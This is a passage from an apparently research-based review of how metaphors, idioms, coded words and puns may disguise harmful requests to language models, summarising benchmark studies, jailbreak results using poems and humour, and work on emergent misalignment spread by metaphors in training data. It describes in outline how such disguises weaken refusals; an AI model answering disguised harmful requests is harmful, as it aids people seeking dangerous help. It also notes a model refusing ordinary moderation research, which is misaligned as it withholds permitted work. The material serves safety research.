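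Metaphors that combine pictures with text look much harder. In *M3R-Bench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model has to decide whether an advertisement or social media post contains a metaphor, name its source and target, and judge its sentiment. GPT-5.5 got everything right on only 18.4% of the items, partly because Jiang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5, label a large pool of posts and kept only those on which fewer than three agreed. They also analysed 100 mistakes by an older model, GPT-4o, and found that about a quarter came from naming an abstract theme instead of the things that the metaphor compares. In the paper's example, a solar farm looks like a flowing river, and a model that answers "environmental protection" has identified the topic but not the comparison.

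Benchmark scores could overstate how well a model would follow a disguised request, because a vague grasp of the topic might be enough for a multiple-choice test but would be little use to someone who wanted specific instructions. The scores could also understate it, since a long poem or story gives a reader many more clues than a six-word sentence, and none of these benchmarks tested extended allegories. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can give human-like answers while its internal pattern of similarities between meanings differs from people's. Only the answer matters to an attacker, but such a model may fail on different metaphors.

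### Metaphors in training data

Metaphors can also influence people's reasoning without hiding anything. In an experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), people who read a description of crime as a "beast" favoured policing and prisons more than people who read a description of it as a "virus". *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether metaphors in training data influence models in a similar way.

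Hu and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to give harmful answers on one subject starts giving them on others. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice may begin to give dangerous advice about computer security. They suspected that metaphors help the behaviour spread, because a word such as "bypass" links different subjects.

In the first experiment, researchers trained models on 42,700 ordinary poems before training them on harmful advice. They then asked the models questions on other subjects and measured how often a judge model rated the answers as major or critical failures. For Qwen3-32B, the poetry training raised the failure rate from 24.5% to 53.8% on security questions and from 23.8% to 60.4% on legal ones. For a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 7.0% to 16.4% on security questions.

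The comparison models had no extra training in place of the poems, so training on any large body of new text might have had a similar effect. A follow-up with the smaller model replaced the metaphors in the poems with blanks. The security rate was 12.9%, compared with 7.0% without poetry and 16.4% with complete poems. By this measure, metaphors would account for 3.5 of the 9.4 added percentage points, a little over a third, and for just over half of the increase on medical questions. These shares could be too high, because the blanks also damaged the poems in other ways.

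The second experiment had a better control. The team took 19,000 harmful medical answers and replaced 49,772 metaphors with blanks. In another copy, they blanked the same number of tokens at random. They then trained one model on each copy:

| Model and test questions | Random blanks, % misaligned | Metaphors blanked, % misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, security | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, legal | 28.0 | 19.3 |
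| Qwen3-32B, general truthfulness | 18.3 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, security | 37.0 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, legal | 47.0 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, general truthfulness | 50.8 | 46.0 |

Each row is based on 400 or 500 questions. The first two differences are too large to be sampling error, but each of the other four could be, although all six are in the same direction. Hu and colleagues infer that metaphors influence larger models more. Results for two sizes of Qwen3 are consistent with this, with a gap of 8.7 points for the larger model and 2.6 for the smaller.

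The main weakness is the tool used to find the metaphors. On a standard test, only 49% of the words it marked were metaphorical, and it found only 45% of the metaphors. About half of the words the team removed may therefore have been literal. The missed metaphors would tend to make the measured effect too small, but the wrongly marked words are a more serious problem. If the tool tends to mark vivid or forceful words, blanking the words it marks removes more of the harmful message than blanking random words, many of which are "the" or "of". A fairer control would blank literal words that carry as much meaning.

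The judge is less of a concern, even though the same model, Qwen3-32B, also found the metaphors. People checked 200 ratings and found the judge too severe more often for the model trained without metaphors, so correcting that error would widen the gap.

Metaphors in good examples also seemed to help correct a misaligned model. When the team used only ten examples, 24.5% of the model's answers were still critical failures if the metaphors had been removed, compared with 16.5% if random words had been removed instead. With 100 examples, the difference shrank to 1.5 percentage points.

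None of these experiments used metaphor to disguise a request, so they are not evidence about jailbreaks. As in Xiao and colleagues' training on harmless requests for poems, harmless literary material changed how a model behaved afterwards. But Hu and colleagues always combined the poems with deliberately harmful training, so their results are no reason to remove poetry from ordinary training data.

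### Understanding and refusal on the same requests

Better reading makes a disguised request more dangerous unless refusals improve as well. Suppose a model understands a share *u* of disguised requests and refuses a share *r* of those it understands. If it can give no useful help with a request that it has misunderstood, its rate of harmful answers *h* has an upper limit:

$$h\le u(1-r)$$

A model that understands half the requests and refuses half of those gives harmful answers to at most 25% of all requests. If an upgrade raises its understanding to 95% and it still refuses half of the requests it understands, the limit rises to 47.5%. To keep the limit at 25%, the model would have to refuse about 74% of the requests it understands.

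Estimating *u* and *r* requires testing both on the same requests, as studies have done for other kinds of prompt. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that process images and sound as well as text. The assistants refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they understood and answered the rest. They refused about half as often, 24.4% of the time, when they did not understand the request. Two of the assistants refused similar shares of requests overall, but one mostly understood the requests it refused and the other mostly did not, which the refusal rate alone would not have shown.

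*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models could summarise the harmful goal of a request. In languages with little training data, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters held steady at around 70% harmful answers for requests they could summarise, while the rate fell from 64% to 54% for requests they could not summarise. Poor understanding reduced the harm, but less than one might expect. Some models probably understood more than their summaries showed.

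*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) separates the two abilities most carefully. It tested ten open models on harmful requests in unusual scripts or spellings. To measure understanding, Bin Safi showed a model the altered request with four similar meanings and recorded which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. The model wrote nothing, so it could not refuse. For one kind of alteration, Qwen3-4B identified the right meaning 78.5% of the time but refused only 5% of the requests when it had to respond to them. It refused 94% of the same requests in their normal script.

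Across the tests, models refused only 18% of the requests whose meaning they could identify. Most of the other answers were off topic, and specific harmful content appeared in at most 4.5% of answers for any model and alteration. The models could work out the meaning when asked for it directly but often did not use it in an ordinary reply. When Bin Safi had them decode the request before answering, refusals rose in 11 of 15 comparisons. A high score on a metaphor benchmark may therefore overstate *u*, because a benchmark question makes it clear that there is a meaning to find.

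No comparable study of metaphor seems to exist, but the attack results set a rough lower limit on understanding. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave unsafe answers to 77% of the machine-made poems, so it must have understood most of them, even allowing for some errors by the judges. Low rates are harder to interpret. Small models do worse on the metaphor tests, which is compatible with the suggestion that some resist poems because they cannot decode them, but none of those tests used the attack poems.

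Bin Safi's method could settle the question for open models. Researchers would take a set of metaphorical harmful requests, test whether a model can pick out each one's meaning from several close alternatives, and then submit the same requests as ordinary prompts. The set would also need a plain version of every request and some harmless metaphors as controls. Developers of closed models may not reveal the probability of each answer, so those models would have to write their choice, which they might refuse to do.

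## Idioms, euphemisms and coded words

People learn most idioms as whole phrases, without working them out as they would a new metaphor. Common idioms appear many times in language models' training text, so they do little to disguise meaning. Coded words disguise it better, because a group can give an ordinary word a meaning that no dictionary records yet. Researchers have tested whether slang weakens refusals, with mixed results, but apparently nobody has tested idioms separately.

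### When people recognise an idiom

Swinney and Cutler (1979), in *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions*, timed people as they decided whether strings of words were acceptable English phrases. People decided faster about idioms such as "break the ice" than about matched phrases such as "break the cup". This held for different kinds of idiom, regardless of how aware participants were that the test contained idioms. Swinney and Cutler concluded that people store an idiom in their mental dictionary as if it were one long word, and start to look it up at the first word while also working out the literal meaning. In 1980 Raymond Gibbs went further, proposing that people go straight to the figurative meaning and need not work out the literal one.

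Such judgements come after a person has understood the phrase. To test listeners earlier, Cacciari and Tabossi (1988), in *The comprehension of idioms*, played them sentences such as one about a tennis player who was "in seventh heaven" after a good match. As the idiom ended, a string of letters appeared on a screen, and listeners had to decide whether it was a real word. People do this faster when the word is related to a meaning they already have in mind. "Happy" therefore tests for the figurative meaning and "saint" for the literal meaning of "heaven", while "umbrella" is related to neither.

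When listeners could predict the idiom before it ended, they responded faster to the word related to its figurative meaning. When they could not recognise it until the last word, they responded faster to the word related to its literal meaning. After a 300-millisecond delay, they responded faster to both related words than to the unrelated one, even with these late-recognised idioms. If people looked up idioms from the first word, the figurative meaning should have been ready by the end in every case. Cacciari and Tabossi proposed instead that people process an idiom word by word, like any other phrase, until they reach a "key" that lets them recognise the whole.

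Context can help people recognise an idiom sooner. Tabossi and Cacciari (1988), in *Context Effects in the Comprehension of Idioms*, put 11 of the late-recognised idioms in sentences that suggested the figurative meaning, such as one about a woman who quarrels with her boyfriend and sends him to the devil. Participants now responded to the figurative word in 622 milliseconds on average and to the literal one in 616, compared with 665 for an unrelated word. The figurative meaning was available sooner, but the literal meaning of the last word still came to mind.

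That experiment used data from only 30 people, and none of its Italian idioms had a sensible literal use. It therefore shows when people grasp the figurative meaning, but not how they choose between two possible readings. Later work on speech supports a compromise between the theories. *Lexical access during the production of idiomatic phrases* (Sprenger, Levelt and Kempen, 2006) found that a prompt containing one of the phrase's words helped people produce idioms faster, and that the effect was smaller for literal phrases. The researchers take this as evidence that an idiom has its own entry in memory, linked to the entries for its words.

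### One phrase, two readings

"Break the ice" can also be meant literally. In "Priya told a joke to break the ice", the joke shows that the meaning is figurative. In "The crew used poles to break the ice around the hull", the poles and the hull show that it is literal. "Somebody has to break the ice" is ambiguous, since it could refer to a dinner party or a frozen harbour. A model that has only memorised the idiom will interpret the first sentence correctly but may misread the second.

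*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand idioms in context. Its benchmark, MIDI, has 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, none of them English. Native speakers wrote a figurative sentence for each idiom and a literal one for about 80% of them. They also revised short dialogues that GPT-5 had drafted. The model reads the sentence or dialogue and chooses among four meanings, so random guessing would score 25%.

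| Model | Chinese, Japanese and Russian: figurative / literal, % correct | 12 languages and dialects with little training data: figurative / literal, % correct | All items, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 / 40.2 | 94.8 / 52.9 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 / 35.2 | 86.7 / 58.9 | 74.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 96.9 / 43.8 | 76.4 / 53.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 87.5 / 42.3 | 70.7 / 45.2 | 63.6 |
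| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4 / 67.0 | 35.7 / 60.1 | 57.5 |

The strongest models nearly always recognised a figurative use in the three major languages but were wrong about most literal ones. They seem to default strongly to the figurative meaning. When Almheiri and colleagues gave models an idiom with no context and offered both meanings, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the figurative one by 79 percentage points. Mixtral, which had almost no preference, was the best of the nine models at recognising literal uses. Almheiri and colleagues conclude that a strong figurative default makes models worse at literal reading. The contrast with Mixtral supports this, but the three models with the strongest defaults differ by only two points on literal uses, so their ranking adds little evidence.

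The wording of the test may also have lowered the literal scores. The question was "What does the phrase [idiom] mean?", which sounds like a request for a dictionary definition, so a model could understand a story about a frozen harbour and still give the definition. Native speakers of nine of the languages evidently understood the question as intended, because they got 94% right on a sample, compared with 81% for the best proprietary model in each language and 72% for the best open one. But those nine languages did not include Chinese, which supplies nearly half of the idioms in the group where the models' literal scores were lowest.

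Some of the low overall scores are also suspicious. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 31%, barely better than guessing, but a Qwen3 model of the same size chose the right meaning for 88% of the Chinese metaphors in Cao and colleagues' test. Trouble with the answer format could explain this gap better than ignorance of idioms.

*Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) presents MIDAS, an older and much larger collection that does include English. It has 64,660 idioms in six languages. Each question lists five possible meanings for an idiom, without context. To pass a question, a model has to choose correctly three times, with the options in a different order each time, so guessing would pass only (1/5)³ = 0.8% of the questions. GPT-4o passed 91% in English and Chinese, 88% in German, and 72% to 73% in Korean, Arabic and Turkish.

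Kim and colleagues also tried to separate memory from inference. They counted an idiom as memorised if the model could supply its last word, as in "every cloud has a silver …". GPT-4o correctly interpreted 96.4% of the memorised English idioms and 90.4% of the others, compared with 85.9% and 72.4% in Turkish. Memory helps, but the models also did well on idioms they could not complete, and example sentences raised their scores further. Some of the "unmemorised" idioms were probably familiar, since a model may interpret a phrase correctly without being able to finish it. Common idioms are also easier to complete, and models may interpret them better because they appear more often in training data.

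Other tests don't ask directly what an idiom means. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) has models continue sentences that contain one of 245 idioms. The word a model adds after a phrase such as "because she was so" indicates whether it has read the idiom figuratively or literally. *IdioLink* (2026) tests whether a search system can match an idiom to passages that express the same idea in other words, rather than to passages that use the same phrase literally.

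Invented idioms test memory more strictly, since no model can have seen them. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) tests whether models can tell real Persian idioms and proverbs from plausible fakes. A model that confidently explains a fake one is inferring the meaning from the words, which is useful for new expressions but can cause errors with real ones.

### Words that change to escape a filter

Users of a moderated website have a reason to coin expressions and to keep replacing them. Suppose a forum bans all talk of cake, and its members start to call cake "gravel". The moderators can add "gravel" to their list of forbidden words, but people with driveways use the word too. Two measures describe the result:

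$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{cake posts removed}}{\text{all posts removed}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{cake posts removed}}{\text{all cake posts}}$$

If 1,000 posts contain "gravel" and 50 of them are about cake, a ban on the word has a precision of 5%. Its recall is 100% if every cake post uses the word. When members notice their posts disappearing, they switch to "velvet". Recall then falls to zero, but the ban still removes the 950 posts about driveways. Adding "velvet" to the list removes posts about dressmaking too, and members switch words again. A longer list can therefore do more harm to ordinary users every month without catching more of the posts it targets.

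A language model can detect coded words from context instead of a list. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on Chinese online reviews, giving them a definition and some examples of coded language and asking whether each review contained any. The phrase in the title presumably works by sound, since *bào*, the Chinese for "newspaper", resembles *bù hǎo*, "not good", said quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall but flagged more innocent reviews, a small Qwen model had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of recall and precision. A moderator choosing among them would have to decide whether it is worse to miss coded language or to flag innocent reviews.

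People who use "algospeak", wording altered to get past automatic moderation, face a trade-off because their readers still have to understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off. The study disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways, each to five degrees, which produced 700 items. Seven models then classified each item by whether it contained misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to recover the original words.

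For each kind of disguise, the team fitted a curve to the share *E* of statements that escaped detection after *n* changes:

$$E(n)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(n-n_0)}}$$

Here *n*₀ is the number of changes at which half of the statements escape detection, and *k* is the steepness of the curve. For code words tested on GPT-4o-mini, *n*₀ was about 2.7 and *k* about 1.5. The curve predicts that 7% of statements escape after one substitution and 87% after four, though the observed figure after four was 80%. With paraphrases, half of the statements escaped after about 4.4 changes. Unusual spellings hardly worked, and the model still caught more than 80% of the statements after five of them.

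GPT-4o-mini failed to decode the code words much sooner than it failed to detect the misinformation. After a single substitution, it recovered the original word only 40% of the time but still flagged most of the statements, presumably because the rest of the sentence made them recognizable. So in this test, a disguise that fooled the detector was also unreadable to a reader with the same knowledge. People who share a code would do better, but Fillies and colleagues tested no human readers. They also required a nearly exact reconstruction of each word, which a reader doesn't need to understand the point of a sentence.

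The same limit applies to jailbreaks, except where the main model knows a code word that a separate, weaker classifier doesn't.

Safety training can also hinder moderation. *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) compares its own system with others on euphemisms for drugs, weapons and sex. It leaves out GPT-4o and similar models because GPT-4o declined to decode the euphemisms, citing the sensitive material. The excluded models include some of those most likely to do well.

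Results on established slang are weak evidence of how models handle words that appeared last month. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) reports that GPT-4o does well on many slang tasks, although the slang it produces differs in structure from human slang. The paper's human examples come from dictionaries, and the researchers acknowledge that these miss some of the ways slang changes.

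### Does slang weaken refusals?

For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) put 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics into 20 forms, including one that used slang and one that replaced everyday words with technical terms. The table gives the share of requests that eight models fulfilled in the original wording, and the change in percentage points for each of these two forms.

| Model | Original wording, % fulfilled | Slang | Technical terms |
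|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 | +9 | +10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22 | +5 | +10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | +3 | +15 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68 | 0 | +8 |
| Gemma-7B | 18 | −4 | +17 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35 | −4 | +13 |
| Mistral-7B | 67 | −11 | +16 |

With 440 requests, a change of five or six points could be chance. Beyond that margin, slang made two models less safe and one safer, and the average change was only about one point. Technical terms raised the rate for every model, by 13.5 points on average. Slang and technical terms both replace the usual words, so unusual vocabulary alone cannot explain the results.

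How well the models understood the prompts may explain part of the difference. Xie and colleagues counted every answer without substantial help as a refusal, so a model that misread the slang looked safe. The two clear increases came from the two models that were probably the most capable of the eight, and the clear decrease came from a small one. Technical terms are usually unambiguous, and they may suggest that the user has a professional reason to ask. The study did not test either explanation. Some of its topics, such as legal advice, are hardly dangerous, which is one reason the rates are so high. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may respond to slang differently.

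### The missing test of idioms

Slang and idioms overlap, but a slang version of a request may contain no idiom. No published study seems to have compared refusal counts for harmful requests that differ only in whether they contain an idiom. No one seems to have tested what happens when an idiom's meaning shifts, either.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, translated harmful questions literally into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then had native speakers rewrite them to sound natural to local people. For some of the Twi questions, the changes included idioms as well as phrasing and style. The team estimated how likely each of four open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, was to begin a standard refusal. The average probability was 1.05% for the literal versions and 1.15% for the local ones.

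That is no evidence that idioms are harmless. The models hardly ever refused the literal versions, so the local wording had almost no refusals left to remove. Oppong and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction *r* for each language, without scaling it to length 1, and calculated how much of the English direction was present in the other language:

$$\text{share retained}=\frac{r_{\text{English}}\cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}}\cdot r_{\text{English}}}\times 100\%$$

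The share of the English signal retained was below 10% in nearly every case, and sometimes negative. Only Llama in Swahili retained much of it, with 27.3% for the literal questions and 27.7% for the local ones. Local wording made no difference there, the one case with a substantial signal to weaken. A useful test of idioms would have to start from a language in which the model reliably refuses the plain request.

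Familiar idioms probably do little to get around safety training. Models lean towards the figurative reading, so they should recognise a well-known idiom for killing or stealing about as easily as the plain verb, and safety training probably includes some of these phrases. English also has many idioms for dying and lying but none for the steps of a chemical procedure, so an idiom can seldom replace more than a small part of a detailed request. A rare or regional idiom could work better, since a model might understand it without having seen a request that contained it refused. If a phrase has changed its meaning since the model's training ended, the model will probably assume the old meaning unless the context reveals the new one.

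## Puns and words with two meanings

A pun depends on two meanings at once, whereas readers of an ordinary sentence soon choose one meaning for an ambiguous word. Psychologists have timed how people make that choice and measured what a sentence needs to keep both meanings available. Language models recognise most puns, but they also mistake many sentences that merely look like puns for real ones. Some evidence suggests that a humorous prompt can weaken a model's refusals, but apparently no one has tested whether a real double meaning can do so.

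### How people settle on one meaning

In 1979, David Swinney tested whether people who hear an ambiguous word think only of the meaning that fits the context. Participants listened to a story in which a man finds "spiders, roaches and other bugs" in a government building. "Bugs" can mean insects or hidden microphones, but the mention of spiders makes it obvious that these are insects. As the word ended, participants had to decide whether letters on a screen formed a real word, the same test that Cacciari and Tabossi later used for idioms. *Semantic facilitation across sensory modalities in the processing of individual words* (Swinney, Onifer and colleagues, 1979) had shown that hearing a word speeds up such decisions about related words.

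People responded faster to both "ant" and "spy" than to an unrelated word such as "sew", even though nothing in the story suggested microphones. Onifer and Swinney (1981) report in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension* that when the word appeared four syllables later, people responded faster only if it was related to the meaning that fitted the context. Context seemed to select a meaning after both had come to mind, and listeners did not notice the other meaning.

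Critics pointed out that the two meanings of each test word were about equally common. If half the participants thought first of insects and the other half of microphones, the average would show both meanings even though each person had retrieved only one. Perhaps people try the most common meaning first and stop as soon as they find one that fits.

Onifer and Swinney chose 16 words with one common meaning, which 89% of people on average thought of first, and one rare meaning. Even in sentences that called for the common meaning, people responded faster to words related to the rare meaning immediately after the ambiguous word, but not 1.5 seconds later. Someone who stopped at the first meaning that fit would never have reached the rare one.

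Researchers disagree about whether people use context only after retrieving a word. *Words in context* argues from recordings of brain responses that retrieving a word and fitting it into its context happen partly in parallel. *Processing Homophones Interactively*, a 2018 eye-movement study, says that decades of research have produced no definitive answer. Both sides agree that people usually end up with one meaning.

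A pun requires the reader to keep both meanings of a word in mind. *The Effect of Salience on Chinese Pun Comprehension* gives the example "During branding, cowboys have sore calves", where "calves" means both young cattle and the cowboys' lower legs. It is still unclear whether people retrieve the two meanings of a pun together or one after the other.

### Measuring a double meaning

Kao, Levy and Goodman (2013), in *The Funny Thing About Incongruity*, proposed two measures of what makes a pun work. One of their examples is "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out," which can mean that he pulled a rabbit out of a hat or that he tore out his hair.

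The first measure, ambiguity, is high when both meanings are plausible. A simple model of a reader estimates the probability *P*(*m* | *w*) of each meaning *m* given the words *w* of the sentence. It considers how common "hare" and "hair" are and how closely people think each is related to the other words. Ambiguity is the entropy of the result:

$$\text{ambiguity}=-\sum_{m}P(m\mid w)\,\ln P(m\mid w)$$

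With two meanings, the highest possible score is ln 2, or about 0.69, when each has a probability of 50%. The magician sentence scores 0.570, which corresponds to a split of roughly 74% to 26%. "The hare ran rapidly through the fields" scores 0.055, which corresponds to a split of about 99% to 1%.

Ambiguity is not enough for a joke, since "I went to the bank" is ambiguous too. The second measure, distinctiveness, is high when different words support the two meanings. For each word *i*, the model estimates the probability *q*ᵢ that the word is relevant to a given meaning, based on a rating *r*ᵢ of how closely the two are related. Distinctiveness is the distance between the two resulting patterns of relevance (a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence). Under the model's assumptions, it reduces to a sum over the words:

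$$\text{distinctiveness}=\sum_i \left(q_i^{\text{hare}}-q_i^{\text{hair}}\right)\left(r_i^{\text{hare}}-r_i^{\text{hair}}\right)$$

A word that is equally related to both meanings adds nothing. "Magician" is much more closely related to "hare", and "pulled" to "hair", so both add a lot. To check this, an assistant changed one word in each of 40 puns to spoil the joke. Here the magician became a professor:

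| Sentence | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness | Funniness (standardised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pun about the magician | 0.570 | 3.405 | 1.71 |
| The same sentence about a professor | 0.575 | 2.698 | 0.33 |
| The hare ran rapidly through the fields. | 0.055 | 2.791 | −0.40 |
| Most people have lots of hair on their heads. | 0.00003 | 3.920 | −0.34 |

The professor sentence is just as ambiguous as the pun, because the spelling still suggests a hare and the rest of the sentence suggests hair. But no other word suggests the animal, so distinctiveness falls by 0.7 and most of the humour disappears. The last sentence has the highest distinctiveness of the four, but this does not make it funny, because only one of its meanings is plausible.

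Together, the two measures explained about 15% of the variation in how funny people found 235 sentences. That share is modest, but the model leaves out everything else about a joke, including grammar and timing. Kao, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *A Computational Model of Linguistic Humor in Puns*, later found that distinctiveness also separates very funny puns from mediocre ones, while ambiguity does not. Among puns, the correlation between ambiguity and funniness was only 0.03, according to a summary in Linglib, an online code library of linguistic research.

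### Puns that somebody has broken

Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, used a similar trick on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral 3 24B, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained to imitate R1. These models did well on an established collection of puns and ordinary sentences, but many of its puns follow stock patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". Of the 173 test sentences that fit one of six such patterns, 171 were puns, so a model could identify them by recognising the pattern without understanding the joke.

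Their first new test, PunnyPattern, has 600 puns that follow these patterns and 600 sentences that follow them but aren't puns, such as one about a former comedian whose life became "chaotic" instead of "a joke". DeepSeek-R1 found 98.3% of the puns, but only 69.5% of the sentences it called puns were puns, which means it mislabeled about 43% of the non-puns. The same calculation gives about 22% for GPT-4o, the most precise of the seven models.

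The second test, PunBreak, starts from 200 puns and replaces the word that carries the double meaning. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", for example, "dragon" sounds like "drag on". The replacement can be a synonym of the written word ("wyvern"), a synonym of the hidden one ("prolong"), a nonsensical phrase with a similar sound ("brag gone") or a random word ("tick"). None of the four versions is a proper pun, so the right answer is always "no".

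GPT-4o, the best model overall, gave that answer for only 33% of the sound-alike versions and 59% of the versions that used a synonym of the hidden word. Each model correctly rejected at least 80% of a separate set of random sentences, so the models were not calling everything a pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo report that accuracy fell overall by 15% on PunnyPattern and 50% on PunBreak.

They also asked the models to name the two words and meanings behind each supposed pun. Five native English speakers then examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models. In 165 of the 240 answers, at least one of the meanings the model gave had no support in the sentence. In 116, the two words did not look or sound enough alike to make a pun. Only 34 gave a word a meaning it does not have. The models therefore usually defined the words correctly but often gave meanings that did not fit the rest of the sentence.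 Distinctiveness roughly measures whether the rest of the sentence supports both meanings.

Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that models make some of these errors by silently repairing the puns. A person who sees "tendency to wyvern" might likewise guess the original joke and call the sentence a bad pun. The researchers also suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them too willing to say "yes".

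Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2025), in *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?*, compared people with language models on a similar test. They wrote 350 jokes like the one in the title, whose answer is "dogma", and made two spoiled versions of each by changing the animal or object in the question. People understood 88% of the real jokes and rejected 91% of the spoiled ones. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 78% on the real jokes but less than 5% on the spoiled ones. Vocabulary doesn't explain the low score, because o3-mini got 94% right when it had to supply the missing punchline, while people got 86%.

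### Newer models

No one seems to have published PunBreak results for current models. The closest test uses illustrated puns. *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) combines 445 of them, such as two pears holding hands over the caption "We make a great pear", with 890 versions in which the wordplay no longer works. The table shows results for puns on words that sound alike, then for puns on two meanings of one word.

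| Model | Non-puns rejected, yes-or-no question, % | Non-puns rejected when the model must explain, % | Puns recognised when the model must explain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 / 21 | 79 / 66 | 84 / 87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38 / 24 | 91 / 88 | 79 / 76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27 / 21 | 69 / 63 | 97 / 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 / 10 | 35 / 24 | 97 / 98 |

On the yes-or-no question, GPT-5.1 was barely better than GPT-4o. It improved greatly when it had to identify the words and meanings, although it then missed more real puns. When Xu and colleagues asked whether an item was *not* a pun, instead of whether it was one as in the results above, GPT-5.1 rejected about 20 points more of the non-puns. A model that recognizes double meanings when asked about puns may not detect them in an ordinary request, just as Bin Safi's models could decode altered text when asked to but often did not otherwise.

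Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PunGraph*, collected more than 5,700 written puns from public websites. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash helped to label them, but the models tested were older or smaller. One analysis examined why the small model Qwen2.5-7B fails to find the hidden word in a pun based on sound. It scored the similarity of two words by writing each in phonetic symbols and counting the changes needed to turn one into the other:

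$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{length of the longer word}}$$

"Sail" and "sale" score 1 for similarity in sound, and "bat" and "cat" score 0.67 because one sound in three differs. Many of the model's wrong guesses had low scores, so they did not sound like the word in the pun. Text-based models learn pronunciation only indirectly, from spelling and from what people write about sounds. *Words at Play* (2026) instead uses spoken puns to test models that process audio.

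### What a pun would have to do to a refusal

Suppose again that a developer has trained a model never to give out cake recipes. Somebody writes, "My team needs a good batter. What should go into one?" The question could be about baseball or baking.

If the model reads the pun as a question about baseball, it recommends strength and practice instead of giving a recipe. If it reads the pun as a question about baking, it can recognise the forbidden request and refuse. It might give the recipe anyway, but then it has failed to refuse a request it understood, and the pun didn't cause the failure. The pun would be responsible only if the model decided to answer based on the baseball meaning but wrote its answer based on the baking meaning.

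Let *p* be the probability that the harmful meaning governs each of these two steps. If one interpretation always governs both, the split never happens. If the steps were completely independent, it would happen with probability

$$p(1-p)\le \tfrac14$$

which is highest when the two meanings are equally likely. A higher rate would require the safety decision and the answer to respond to different words in the same prompt. Since both usually come from one network reading one text, this seems unlikely for most puns, but it is not impossible. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and Chua and colleagues found attacks in which the harm signal returned only after the model had begun to answer. A separate classifier makes a split easier, because it might think of baseball while the main model thinks of baking. The main model could still refuse.

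*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) describes the closest measured case to a pun. It reports that a prompt can make a harmless word take on a harmful meaning inside a model, and that the model may then answer the harmful request without refusing. It argues that safety checks relied too heavily on the word's surface meaning. The word has no such second meaning in ordinary English, so this is closer to a code word than to a pun, where both meanings are already familiar.

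Wordplay is also limited in practice because a useful answer to a harmful request usually depends on details, and each detail that points the model to the harmful meaning can also prompt it to refuse. A pun requires a word that happens to have two meanings or sound like another word, so it is harder to extend over a whole procedure than a metaphor.

### Humour without a double meaning

The published work on humour and refusal concerns humour as a tone or setting rather than puns. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Bypassing Safety Guardrails in LLMs Using Humor*, found that models could give unsafe answers when a humorous prompt contained an unsafe request. Removing the humour could make the method less effective, and so could adding more, possibly because too much joking distracts the model from the request. The prompt includes the unsafe request itself, and the humour does not give it a second,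 innocent meaning. The result is therefore more like the effect of fear or compassion in *Say It Differently* than like a pun.

Two other studies sound relevant but address different questions. *HumorReject* (2025) uses humour as a defence, so that a model's safety depends less on opening with a standard refusal. *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization* (2026) examines the risks of having a model rewrite material as comedy, since the resulting joke may be harmful.

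No published experiment seems to have compared refusals of the same harmful request with and without a genuine pun. The spoiled puns of Kao and colleagues could serve as a control, because they keep the ambiguous word and change only the context that supports one of its meanings. If refusals differed between two such versions, the ambiguous word alone could not be the reason. Researchers would also have to record which meaning each answer addressed, since a model that responds only to the harmless meaning, for example by giving batting advice, has not been jailbroken. They would need to test harmless puns too, because models sometimes refuse an innocent request over a word that also has a violent meaning.

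## Garden-path sentences and other structural ambiguity

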